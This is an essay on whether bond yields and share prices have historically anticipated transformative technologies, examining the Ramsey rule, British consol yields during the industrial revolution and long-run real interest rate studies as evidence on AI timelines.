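# How well financial markets have anticipated transformative technologies

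## What it means for prices to anticipate a technology

Investors buy bonds and shares for future payments, some of them decades away, so every price reflects a guess about the future. Economists have long used these guesses to forecast inflation or company profits. More recently, some have begun using interest rates and share prices to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the usual numerical benchmark is world economic growth above 30% a year. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines.

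If people with money at stake expected growth on that scale within a few decades, long-term interest rates would be far higher than they are. So either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come, a possibility that the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allow. Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not shown up in interest rates in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The lack of a response in rates is evidence against an early arrival if markets foresaw earlier transformations, but weak evidence if they usually missed them.

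### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower, often a government, promises fixed payments on fixed dates to whoever holds the bond on those dates. British consols were government bonds that paid a fixed sum every year and had no repayment date. Their yield, the annual return at the current price, was therefore the yearly payment divided by the price. A consol that paid £3 a year yielded 3% at a price of £100 and 5% at £60. The yield rises when the price falls because the payments stay the same.

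The yield on a bond that makes a single payment at the end is the annual growth rate that turns the price into the payment. A bond that pays £100 in ten years and sells for £74.41 today yields 3%.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a 5% yield with 3% expected inflation is a real rate of 2%. Nobody observes expected inflation directly. Some modern governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the yields on these are close to real rates, but the United States issued its first only in 1997. For earlier periods, historians have to estimate what people expected, and the result depends on the method. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when a forecast based on past inflation would have put inflation over the coming year at 3.7%, while professional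 forecasters expected 2.7%. The two methods therefore give real rates a full percentage point apart, even in a country with excellent statistics. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default, for which lenders wanted compensation, so a high yield in wartime may reflect fear for the state's finances rather than growth.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Suppose people come to expect much higher incomes in twenty years. They have less reason to save for that date, and some reason to borrow now and repay when money is easier to spare. With fewer willing lenders and more borrowers, interest rates rise until the two sides match. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of how bond yields moved around the release of new AI models, start from the same intuition. The textbook version is the Ramsey rule:

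r = δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected annual growth of consumption per person, and δ (delta) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future because it is later. A greater chance of not living to see the future also raises δ, so fear of extinction would push interest rates up, as would hope of growth. The parameter θ (theta) measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them if θ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ = 2.

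Chow and colleagues use δ = 1% and θ = 1 in their example. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to recent rates in rich countries. Growth of 30% a year gives a rate of 31%, which would be unprecedented.

The rule leaves out uncertainty. People who are unsure of their future incomes save as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. In the standard extension, uncertainty lowers the real rate by ½θ² times the variance of growth, or 2 percentage points when θ = 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points. A technology that might enrich everyone or might ruin many people could therefore leave rates flat. Rates also depend on who receives the gains. In a model in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that a result like this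 can arise when the gains go to owners of risky assets while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds get poorer.

New inventions may create another exception. The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra pound is worth less to people as they get richer, but Chow and colleagues concede that a steady arrival of new goods could prevent this. A household that can buy electric light and a radio may want an extra pound as badly as its poorer grandparents did. Nobody knows how strong this effect has been. If it was strong, real interest rates could have stayed flat through a transformation that every investor saw coming.

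### Why share prices are harder to read

A share is part-ownership of a company. It comes with no promised payment, and its holder receives dividends, the part of the profits that the company pays out, if there are any. In the standard formula the price of a share equals the present value of its expected dividends, meaning what they are worth today after discounting:

P = D₁/(1+k) + D₂/(1+k)² + D₃/(1+k)³ + … = sum of D_t/(1+k)^t

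P is today's price, D_t is the dividend investors expect t years from now, and k is the discount rate, the annual rate at which they mark down future payments. For a share, k is the interest rate on safe bonds plus a risk premium, the extra expected return investors require for bearing risk.

A hypothetical canal company digs for ten years, paying nothing, and then pays £10 a year for ever. At a discount rate k of 5%, those payments are worth £200 at the end of year ten (10 divided by 0.05), which is worth about £123 today. If k rises to 8%, today's price falls to about £58, even though investors still expect the same payments.

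Expected growth works on both parts of this formula, since it raises future dividends and, through the Ramsey rule, the rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest case dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption and there is no risk premium. The long sum then shrinks to P = D₁/(k − g), and putting in the Ramsey rule for k turns the denominator into δ + (θ − 1)g. Everything hangs on θ. With δ = 2% and θ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 3% cuts the price from 33 times next year's dividend to 20 times. With θ = ½ the same news lifts it from 67 times to 200 times, and with θ = 1 the price does not move at all. Economists do not agree on which side of 1 the true figure lies: according to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomic papers often set θ above 1 and asset-pricing papers typically set it below. (One sentence in their paper gives the condition the wrong way round. Their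 own example, a θ of 10, has share prices falling strongly on good news about growth, as the formula implies.)

Even when a technology raises profits, today's shareholders may not receive them. Competition can pass them to customers, a government can take them, or they can go to a firm that the public cannot yet invest in. Chow and colleagues (2023) mention OpenAI, whose success would not necessarily have shown up in any index of listed shares. An older example is the Ford Motor Company, which was founded only in 1903 and sold no shares to the public until 1956.

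A rise in AI firms' share prices also need not mean that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study, point out that the shares could rise simply because the firms replace workers at slightly lower cost, which raises profits but does little for growth. They prefer safe bonds as evidence because the payment on a safe bond is fixed, so its price changes only when the discount rate does.

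### Four tests of foresight

Prices reflect four judgments that investors make about a technology: whether it matters, when its effects will arrive, how large they will be, and which firms will profit. Investors can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Later sections examine these judgments for canals, railways, electricity, radio and the internet.

The easiest test to pass is whether investors saw that a technology mattered. Most of the technologies in question are general-purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, which change many industries and keep improving. Investors passed the test if they put large sums into one of these technologies before its effects were clear. In a mania, they pass almost by definition, because a mania is a period of very rapid investment in a new industry and rising prices for its shares. Calling a period a mania does not establish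 whether those prices were irrational.

Errors in timing matter more. If the imaginary canal takes fifteen years to dig and then pays every dividend in full, the share was worth £96, and the buyer at £123 overpaid by more than a quarter. Bonds can give quite precise information about dates because each covers a definite period. Under Chow and colleagues' values for the Ramsey rule, if everyone were certain that growth would stay at 1% for twenty years and then run at 30%, a twenty-year bond would still yield 2%, but a thirty-year bond would yield nearly 11%. A low short-term rate is therefore no evidence about distant events. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as irreconcilable with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) within twenty years. The relevant figure is the thirty-year rate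 of 1.6%, which the paper also reports, because it covers the whole period of the claim.

Economists call a lasting rise in the growth rate of output per person a growth acceleration. Past accelerations were smaller than those people now debate for the future, so they are harder to detect in interest rates. With θ = 1, a rise in growth from 1% to 2% a year would raise the real rate by one percentage point, which is no more than the gap between two reasonable estimates of expected inflation. Growth of 30% would raise the real rate by far more than any such error. A flat interest rate during an earlier transformation may therefore mean only that the effect was too small to detect.

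Unlike government bonds, shares carry information about which firms will succeed. A canal may be a good idea, finished on time and as busy as anyone hoped, until a railway opens beside it and takes the traffic. The canal's shareholders then lose their money even though the economy grows.

### Bad forecasts and unlucky ones

The natural way to judge a security's price is to compare it with its hindsight value, which is what the security would have been worth to a buyer who knew what it would later pay. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, calculated this value for the American stock market back to 1871 by discounting actual dividends at 7.6% a year after inflation.

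A good price should match the average of the hindsight values that were possible when investors set it, weighted by probability, and need not match the one that occurred. Suppose a new company has a one in ten chance of being worth £1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Leaving aside discounting and risk, the right price is £100, even though the company will turn out to be worth either much more or nothing. Bond prices average over possibilities in the same way. If investors in the earlier example gave a 10% chance to 30% growth starting in year twenty, and otherwise expected 1% growth for ever, the thirty-year yield would rise from 2% to about 2.3%. Bond yields can therefore change little even when a fair number of people expect a transformation, or when everyone gives it a fair chance.

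So a long series of misses can prove more than a single miss, which proves little. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, used the fact that a good forecast's errors are unrelated to the forecast. If stock prices are good forecasts of hindsight values, meaning the present value of the dividends later paid, then the variance of hindsight values must equal the variance of prices plus the variance of the errors. Prices should therefore swing less than hindsight values, but American share prices swung far more. Shiller concluded that the crash of 1929 to 1932 was not a mistake that rational people might have made. Critics replied that investors may have been weighing real news about disasters that never occurred, a possibility that a century of data cannot easily exclude.

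A bubble here means prices above what the information available at the time could justify. Applying this definition requires a model of the right price, and economists disagree about the models. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, avoid the problem by defining a bubble as a large boom that a crash then reverses. This makes bubbles countable, but the definition does not distinguish unlucky forecasts from bad ones, and it can be applied only after the crash. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, describes a case from Genoa in 1602, when shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution that managed government contracts, doubled in price and their yield fell from 3% to 1½%. The price did not return to its old level until 1683, though the rise looks like a bubble to a modern eye.

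### The hindsight trap

Historians of technology investing choose their cases in hindsight, from technologies that succeeded and booms that crashed. Suppose one in twenty promising inventions changes the world, and investors correctly price each at a twentieth of what success would be worth. A historian who studies only the successes will find that the market undervalued every one of them twentyfold, because the nineteen failures, for which investors overpaid, are left out. In a study of booms that crashed, prices will always look too high. Even a market with perfect judgment would therefore seem both to miss revolutions and to overreact to them.

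Celebrated forecasters are selected in the same way. Eugene Fama, the economist best known for the view that prices reflect available information, complained in a public radio report carried by WNIN (2013) that after each crash the media find someone who predicted it, and nobody checks that person's earlier predictions to see whether they were just lucky.

A fair count of booms includes those that did not crash. Goetzmann examined 3,514 annual returns from national stock markets, mostly since 1900, and found 58 cases in which a market doubled in a calendar year after inflation. Four of those markets halved in the following year, and four doubled again. Within five years, 17% had halved and 22% had doubled again. The American booms of the 1920s and 1990s were slower and count only if a boom is defined as a doubling over three years. After booms of that kind, 9.8% of markets halved within five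 years, compared with 8.4% after any three-year period.

These figures cover whole markets, and most of the one-year doublings took place in emerging economies, so they give a base rate for booms in general but can't be used to judge the railway or internet booms. The evidence for the United States alone is very thin. Goetzmann and colleagues find 65 months since 1792 in which share prices were double their level three years earlier. Ten of those months were followed by a complete reversal within five years and seven by a further doubling, but the three-year windows overlap so much that all seventeen may come from one or two events.

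## Interest rates in Britain during the industrial revolution

Britain industrialised first, and throughout that period its investors could trade consols, government bonds with no maturity date. The price of a consol depends on the distant future as well as the next few years, and under the Ramsey rule its yield should rise when people expect faster growth. In peacetime the yield hardly changed: it was 3.3% in 1792, 3.3% in 1829 and 3.1% in 1858. Investors may have failed to foresee faster growth, but it is also possible that there was too little growth to foresee, or that the bond market was too separate from industry to respond.

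### A slow acceleration

Economic historians used to think that growth had jumped. Figures that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 imply that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, describe how later research lowered such estimates. Nicholas Crafts found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index, and Knick Harley found that older measures of industrial output gave the booming cotton industry too much weight. Antràs and Voth then checked the lower estimates with a different method. If a country produces more from the same labour, capital and land, the people who supply them must be receiving more, so one can work out productivity growth from wages, profits and rents. Productivity growth was slow by this measure too, though it accelerated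 modestly after 1800.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer annual estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues. Output per worker grew by 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, by 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 (a quarter of the older estimate) and by 0.92% from 1830 to 1860. In 1820, after half a century of spinning machines and improved steam engines, a worker produced only 16% more than in 1770. The inventions had changed only a few trades, and textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers even in 1851. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, close to a century after James Watt's patent.

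Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight-line trends to the Broadberry data and found that output per person grew by 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and by 1.03% a year afterwards. The 1822 break is partly a modelling choice, since they picked the dates by eye and then tested nearby alternatives. When they fitted a smoothly changing trend instead, the margins of error were so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. Investors in 1800 were therefore trying to foresee a change that economists using one reasonable method cannot confirm, even with six centuries of data.

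### Consol yields in peace and war

The government created its consolidated 3% stock in 1751. A year later £100 of the stock cost £106¾, a yield of 2.8%. Econlib's *The History of the English Debt* attributes this price, the highest the stock ever reached, to sluggish trade and a shortage of good investments.

The government paid for the wars that followed by selling more 3% stock at whatever price buyers would give. Buyers paid far less than £100 for £100 of stock and could hope for a capital gain once peace came. Four days before the battle of Waterloo in 1815, the government raised £27 million in this way at an interest cost of 5.6% a year.

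| Date | Price of £100 of 3% stock | Yield | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1752 | £106¾ | 2.8% | Peace |
| 1784 | £55 | 5.5% | Aftermath of the American war |
| 1792 | £90 | 3.3% | Last full year before war with France |
| 1797–98 | below £51 at the worst | over 5.9% | War with France |
| August 1815 | £57 | 5.3% | End of the wars |
| 1820 | £68 | 4.4% | Peace |
| 1824 | £91 | 3.3% | Peace, investment boom |
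| 1829 | £90 | 3.3% | Peace |
| 1858 | £97 | 3.1% | Peace |

The yields from 1820 onwards are annual figures from Fisher's *The theory of interest*. In the 1840s the price reached £100 for the first time since the wars, which put the yield at 3%.

Part of the wartime rise in consol yields reflected fear for the state's finances. Clark (1999), in *Government Debt, War, and Crowding Out*, estimated this part using rent charges, which were fixed annual payments that the owner of a house or piece of land owed forever. Some owners owed these payments to the Crown and could end them by paying a lump sum. Their return was the money they no longer owed each year, so a government default could not reduce it. Between 1794 and 1815 this return was generally one or two percentage points below the consol yield, and by the 1820s the gap had closed. A good share of the wartime peak may therefore have been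 a risk premium.

Factors unrelated to growth or war also affected consol yields. Odlyzko (2016) shows that for decades at a time in the nineteenth century, consols cost noticeably more than other British government bonds with the same interest and the same guarantee, so their yield was lower than the rate at which investors would lend to the government through less well-known bonds.

### What the Ramsey rule predicts

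Crafts and Mills found that growth accelerated by 0.76 percentage points, which should have raised the real interest rate by 0.76 points if θ = 1 and by about 1.5 points if θ = 2. War moved consol yields by more than that in both directions. They rose by over 2.5 points between 1792 and 1798 and fell by about 2 points between 1815 and 1824, just as growth was picking up.

Even these predictions apply only once the acceleration has arrived. Before that, the effect on a consol is smaller, because most of its value comes from payments in the near future. At a yield of y, payments after year T make up 1/(1 + y)^T of its value. At 4%, that is 31% for payments after year 30 and 14% for payments after year 50.

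If the going rate in 1752 was 3%, an investor who knew for certain that growth would accelerate in 1822 would have used a discount rate of 3% for the first seventy years and 3.76% (if θ = 1) or 4.52% (if θ = 2) after that. This would have raised the consol yield by only about a tenth of a percentage point, to 3.08% or 3.13%. In 1792, with the acceleration thirty years away, the same knowledge would have put the yield at 3.27% or 3.48%, which is still a small change compared with the effect of the next war.

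The flat yields are harder to explain after 1822. Britain was at peace both then and in 1792, so comparing the two periods removes most of the effect of war. On these numbers, if investors had had perfect foresight, yields would have risen between the two periods by half a percentage point (θ = 1) or a full point (θ = 2), but they did not rise at all. The comparison assumes that investors in both periods expected stable prices in the long run, which is plausible because the pound was convertible into gold in 1792 and again from 1821.

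### Why industrial profits did not reach the bond market

In a modern capital market, a mill owner who could earn 20% on new machinery could offer 6% or 8% to borrow from people holding 4% bonds. Other manufacturers would make competing offers, and bondholders would sell their bonds to lend to them until bond yields rose too. In eighteenth-century Britain, almost every step of this process failed.

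Usury laws limited the interest that private borrowers such as mill owners could offer. The cap was 6% until 1714 and 5% from then on. Parliament lifted it for bills of exchange (short-term commercial debts) in 1833 and abolished it altogether in 1854. A lender who broke the law could forfeit three times the principal and interest. The cap did not apply to the government, so in 1797 and 1798 the state was paying nearly 6% while even the most creditworthy private borrower could offer no more than 5%.

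When the legal cap on interest rates fell in 1714, the median rate at Hoare's Bank, a private bank in London, fell with it, from almost exactly 6% to 5%. Temin and Voth report this in *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment*, which studies 877 loans from the early eighteenth century in the bank's ledgers. The bank made 92% of its interest-bearing loans at the cap. Temin and Voth also looked for hidden fees and required deposits, and found neither. Historians had long assumed that lenders ignored such caps. After 1714, the typical loan became much larger, the bank asked for collateral more often, and borrowers without rank or connections found credit harder to get.

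An interest rate at its legal maximum cannot rise when money becomes scarce, so lenders turn borrowers away instead, which economists call credit rationing. In 1759, during the Seven Years' War, Hoare's bank told a customer that it was not lending to anyone on any security, because it expected depositors to withdraw their money and buy the new government debt. Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, also found that the bank held 29.5% of its assets in cash in wartime and 25.1% in peacetime. The rate a rejected borrower would have been willing to pay, sometimes called the shadow rate, could have doubled without changing any recorded interest rate.

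Adam Smith approved of the cap. He argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that if the law allowed 8% or 10%, the money would go to "prodigals and projectors", because sober people would not agree to pay so much. Projectors were promoters of new schemes and could be inventors as well as swindlers, so the cap could keep both from borrowing.

Temin and Voth studied a single bank, Hoare's, because its records survive. Its customers were noblemen, officers, clergymen and rich traders. Manufacturers had other difficulties raising money. The law allowed a bank no more than six partners, which kept banks small. The Bubble Act of 1720 required new joint-stock companies to have a royal charter, so factory owners could not sell shares without one. Canal companies were the main exception, because each had its own Act of Parliament. Most manufacturers borrowed what they could from family, friends and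 neighbours, and paid for new machinery out of their profits.

### Landowners with bonds, manufacturers with profits

When outside investors cannot put money into a profitable industry, its owners can earn much more than bonds pay. Ventura and Voth (2015), in *Debt into Growth*, base their explanation of British industrialisation on this gap in returns. They estimate that the return on capital in Britain rose from 10% in 1770 to over 23% in 1860, while consols mostly yielded between 3% and 6%. Crafts's revised estimates are lower, at 9.8% in 1770 and 16.9% in 1860, with most of the increase coming by 1800. Some gap was to be expected, because a factory was riskier than a consol and somebody had to manage it. But even on Crafts's figures, the return on capital rose by seven percentage points while peacetime bond yields stayed close to 3%.

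The model in Ventura and Voth has nobles, who own the land and nearly all the savings, and entrepreneurs, who start with almost nothing. Entrepreneurs have a better technology, so each pound they invest creates π times as much capital as a noble's pound. With a working credit market, they would compete to borrow the nobles' savings until the interest rate matched the return on industry. Growth would be fast, and the nobles would collect nearly all the gains. Without a credit market, only the entrepreneurs' own profits go into the new technology. Growth is slow at first, but the entrepreneurs keep what they earn. In a simulated example with π = 3, the entrepreneurs end up owning three quarters of the country's capital, compared with practically none if they had been able to borrow.

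In this model, the nobles can lend to the government instead of investing in farming. As long as the state borrows less than they save, it only has to match the return on farming, so bond yields depend on the old economy. New industry can even lower yields, because its growing stock of capital competes with the nobles' capital for workers and land.

Landowners behaved much as they do in the model. Ventura and Voth cite an estimate by Clark that enclosing common land earned an average of 0.6% a year after costs between 1600 and 1830. It did not earn more than government bonds in any decade. The Earl of Shelburne held 99% of his wealth in government debt when he died in 1751. A century later the Duke of Northumberland spent nearly £1 million improving his estates and eventually earned 2.5% on the money, while consols paid over 3%.

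Ventura and Voth also claim that the debt sped up industrialisation, because nobles who bought bonds instead of draining fields hired fewer labourers, which lowered wages and left manufacturers with higher profits to reinvest. This part of the argument now has less support, because it relied on estimates in which labour's share of national income fell steeply, whereas Crafts finds that it hardly changed between 1770 and 1860. He estimates that profits grew from 17% to 31% of national income at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. The weaker claim, that industry's high returns stayed inside industry, does not depend on what happened to wages.

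### The dispute over crowding out

Economic historians have argued for forty years about a closely related question, whether government borrowing deprived private investment of funds, an effect known as crowding out. Government debt grew from 5% of national income in 1692 to over 200% in 1815, so if British interest rates responded to anything, they should have responded to this increase.

Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that nearly every pound lent to the government would otherwise have been invested in houses, machines and ships. In his model, Britain could have grown twice as fast if it had not fought revolutionary France. Joel Mokyr objected that, if so, real interest rates should have risen. Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski found that nominal rates were somewhat higher during the wars but that real rates were lower, because prices were rising. Williamson replied that lenders expected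 prices to fall again after the war, so the real rate they expected to earn was high. Prices did fall, and a pound bought between 18% and 28% more in 1824 than in 1815, depending on the index. Whether real interest rates were high or low during the wars depends on how much of this fall lenders foresaw, which nobody can say.

Temin and Voth think it was a mistake to look for higher interest rates, because private rates were stuck at the cap. They argue that one has to look instead at how much banks lent, and they conclude from Hoare's balance sheets that wartime borrowing did crowd out private credit.

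Clark's evidence, which covers assets not subject to the interest-rate cap, suggests instead that government borrowing did not crowd out private investment. If the state had absorbed the nation's savings, there would also have been fewer buyers for land, houses and private rent charges. Their prices would have fallen relative to rents, raising returns. Using records of purchases by charities across England and Wales, Clark estimated the return on land at 3.1% in 1790–94, before the war with France had got far, 3.7% in 1795–99, 3.3% in 1810–14 and 3.3% in 1820–24. Returns on rent charges showed no effect of government borrowing either. Brick production, a good guide to building, kept pace with national income.

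Clark found that foreigners' recorded holdings came to less than 3% of government debt between 1801 and 1816, which is evidence against some economists' suggestion that foreigners lent the money. It also weakens a possible explanation for the flat consol yields, that foreign savers with no stake in British growth were setting them. Clark also doubts that the crowding out took place in a part of the economy that his data miss, because land, houses, roads and government debt made up about 80% of private wealth in 1820, while the buildings and machinery of all manufacturing and mining made up about 2%.

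Both sides may be right about their own evidence. Clark's estimates for houses are too imprecise to rule out a moderate squeeze (the return in 1795–99 could have been anywhere from 4.2% to 7.0%), and the wars may have affected a London bank close to the market in government debt more than a parish in Lancashire. Clark calls the stability of private returns "profoundly puzzling". Historians still disagree about whether private interest rates were affected when the government borrowed 15% of national income in 1796, so a change of less than one percentage point in expected growth is unlikely to be detectable in the same records.

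### What contemporaries expected

The leading economists of the time did not predict sustained growth in income per person. Adam Smith thought Britain would keep growing richer for some time, but that a country could eventually acquire all the riches its soil, climate and laws allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food, so higher wages would lead to population growth that pushed wages back down. David Ricardo expected in 1817 that a growing population would have to farm ever poorer land, which would raise food prices and therefore wages, and reduce profits until nobody had a reason to invest. He allowed that better machinery and farming could postpone this.

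Ricardo is an especially useful source because he made a fortune dealing in government bonds and owned a great many of them in 1815. He grew richer when yields fell after Waterloo, but he had bet on peace and did not rely on a forecast of rapid growth.

Smith's view of interest rates was also nearly the opposite of the Ramsey rule. He saw that rates and profits in England had fallen over two centuries of increasing wealth, and that the government of Holland, a richer country, could borrow at 2%. He took low rates as a sign that a country had accumulated plenty of capital. An investor who thought like this and expected Britain to prosper would have expected consol yields to fall.

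The views of three economists may not represent those of every bondholder, but bondholders had little other information. Nobody published figures for national income per person, and Britain held no census until 1801. Observers could see that output and population were both growing. Between 1800 and 1830, total output grew by about 1.6% a year, five times as fast as output per worker.

The small size of the predicted effect is enough to explain the flat yields before 1820. Perfect foresight would have moved yields by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, while war was moving them by two or more, so we cannot infer from consol prices whether investors expected an industrial revolution. For the 1830s to the 1850s, the predicted rise is large enough that some of it should be visible in peacetime, at least if θ = 2. The better explanation for its absence is the separation between bondholders and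 industry. The Ramsey rule concerns the future consumption of the people who buy the bonds, and landowners, whose share of national income was falling, had little reason to expect to be much richer in twenty years. This explanation weakens towards the end of the period, as the usury laws lapsed and more of the middle class bought securities, yet yields in 1858 were still only 3.1%. Hardly anyone is likely to have foreseen sustained growth, but the evidence for that comes much more from Malthus and Ricardo than from consol prices.

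## Real interest rates in later periods of faster growth

Growth accelerated far more sharply in some later periods than in industrialising Britain, so the effect on interest rates should be easier to find. Output per person in Japan grew by 0.9% a year between 1913 and 1950 and by 8.1% a year between 1950 and 1973. The Ramsey rule with θ = 1 implies a rise of about seven percentage points in Japan's real interest rate. No such rise occurred, but the Japanese government was controlling interest rates. Almost every other large acceleration also has its own complication.

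Inflation is the most common complication. The Ramsey rule uses the expected real rate, whereas the realised real rate is a bond's yield minus the inflation that followed. The expected rate can reflect investors' forecasts of growth, but the realised rate also reflects their errors in forecasting inflation. In 1981, ten-year US government bonds yielded about 14%. Forecasters expected inflation of roughly 7% or 8% over the next decade, so the expected real rate was 6% or 7%. Inflation averaged only about 4%, and buyers therefore earned a real return of nearly 10%.

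### Seven centuries of falling rates

*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) presents the longest record of real interest rates. It uses yields on long-term government debt in Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Spain, the United States and Japan. Schmelzing had collected more than 16,000 of these yields, excluding forced loans such as those the Holy Roman Emperor demanded from German cities at 0% in 1361. The global rate is an average of the eight countries' rates, weighted by the size of their economies.

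To estimate expected inflation, Rogoff and colleagues assumed that lenders extrapolated from inflation over the previous seven years, with a weight of 33% on the latest year and 3% on the earliest. Their series is therefore an estimate of the expected real rate.

The global real interest rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points per century, while growth rose. In the table below, which uses averages, growth per person is output growth minus population growth.

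| Period | Output growth (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Growth per person (% a year) | Real interest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.31 | 11.17 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.87 |
| 1800–1914 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 3.67 |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.18 | 1.14 |

Growth per person was two percentage points higher after 1914 than in 1500–1800, and the real rate was nearly five points lower. Rogoff and colleagues filtered out fluctuations shorter than a century and estimated a correlation of −0.45 between output growth and real rates. Seven hundred years of data contain only about seven independent movements of that length, and the 90% interval runs from −0.85 to 0.10, so the true correlation could be zero.

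Much of the negative relationship comes from the long-run downward trend in rates. Compared with a straight line that passes through the overall average and falls by 1.7 points a century, rates were 0.6 points lower in 1500–1800, 0.7 points higher in 1800–1914 and 0.1 points higher after 1914. Relative to the trend, then, rates rose when growth first accelerated and fell when it accelerated again. This crude calculation suggests that the averages show no clear relationship between growth and rates once the trend is removed.

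Rogoff and colleagues also looked for structural breaks, dates at which a series shifts permanently. They used one test that searches all dates and another that checks five dates chosen in advance from the historical literature. Only two turning points appear consistently: the Black Death in the 1340s and the financial crisis of 1557, when Spain, France and the States General of the Low Countries defaulted together. The search of all dates found no break in the global series. It found one in France in 1954, near the start of that country's fastest growth, but none after the Second World War in Germany, Italy or Japan, which were also booming. In Britain it found a break in 1814, which fits the end of the Napoleonic wars better than the start of industrialization, and that break does not appear in a separate British series that begins in 1703.

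Deviations from the trend did not last long either. A typical deviation shrank by half within one to three years, although this took about seven years between 1914 and 1980. An acceleration in growth that lasted for decades should have kept rates above the trend for as long. The same economists, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, found a similar pattern in short-term rates, again with few breaks, in *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data* (2025).

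The cause of the long decline is still unsettled. Governments have become less likely to default, and their bonds have become easier to sell. Either change would lower yields regardless of growth. Rogoff and colleagues also mention a theory that people have grown more patient over the centuries because patient families had more children. In the Ramsey rule, greater patience would lower δ, which could have hidden a rise in θg.

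### The United States since 1890

American data avoid some of these problems but support the Ramsey rule no better. Lunsford and West (2017), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared short-term real rates, mostly from 1890 to 2016, with over twenty variables that economists had proposed as influences. They estimated expected inflation with a statistical forecast and averaged the data over ten years to remove booms and recessions.

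If faster technological progress raises real interest rates, those rates should be positively correlated with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. Lunsford and West found a negative correlation, which they call puzzling and do not try to explain. GDP growth had the expected positive correlation with real rates from 1950 to 2016, but not over the full period. Growth in total hours worked was positively correlated with real rates, so the part of GDP growth that went with higher rates was more work rather than better technology. The share of people aged 40 to 64, who tend to be saving for retirement, was negatively correlated with real rates.

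One possible reason for the negative correlation is the 1940s, when American productivity grew quickly while the government held interest rates down and inflation was high. A single decade matters a great deal because Lunsford and West's 118 ten-year averages overlap, and 1890 to 2016 contains only twelve separate decades.

James Hamilton and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2016, and Lunsford and West cite them as further evidence that growth and real rates have no reliably positive long-run correlation. According to Rogoff and colleagues, the only systematic relationship Hamilton's group found was between American and world real rates, as the gap between them tended to return to a stable level. That is roughly what one would expect if capital can move between countries. A country whose growth accelerates can then borrow from abroad, which limits how far its own interest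 rate rises, so the place to look for the effect of faster growth is the world rate.

### Evidence from inflation-linked bonds

Chow and colleagues think these studies used the wrong measure. They prefer yields on inflation-linked bonds, which require no estimate of expected inflation. They also subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, using surveys of professional forecasters that cover 89 countries over about thirty years. For both kinds of bond, they subtracted an estimate of default risk based on the price of insurance against government default.

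The same surveys asked forecasters about growth over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each country's real rate with the change in its expected growth:

change in real rate = α + β × change in expected growth

If the simple Ramsey rule held and nothing else interfered, β would equal θ. Twelve versions of this regression used either GDP or consumption, one of the two kinds of bond, and changes measured between consecutive surveys, over two years or over five years. All twelve coefficients were positive, ranging from about 0.2 to 1 and averaging 0.53. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. Errors in the growth data tend to pull such coefficients towards zero, so the true response may be stronger.

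Expected growth explained very little of the variation in real interest rates. The regressions accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates and at most 27% of the variation in levels. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the Ramsey rule is unlikely to fully explain real rates. To avoid outliers, they also dropped observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Most results hold when these observations are included, but the main analysis leaves out the sudden, large revisions that are the closest thing in the data to news of a growth acceleration.

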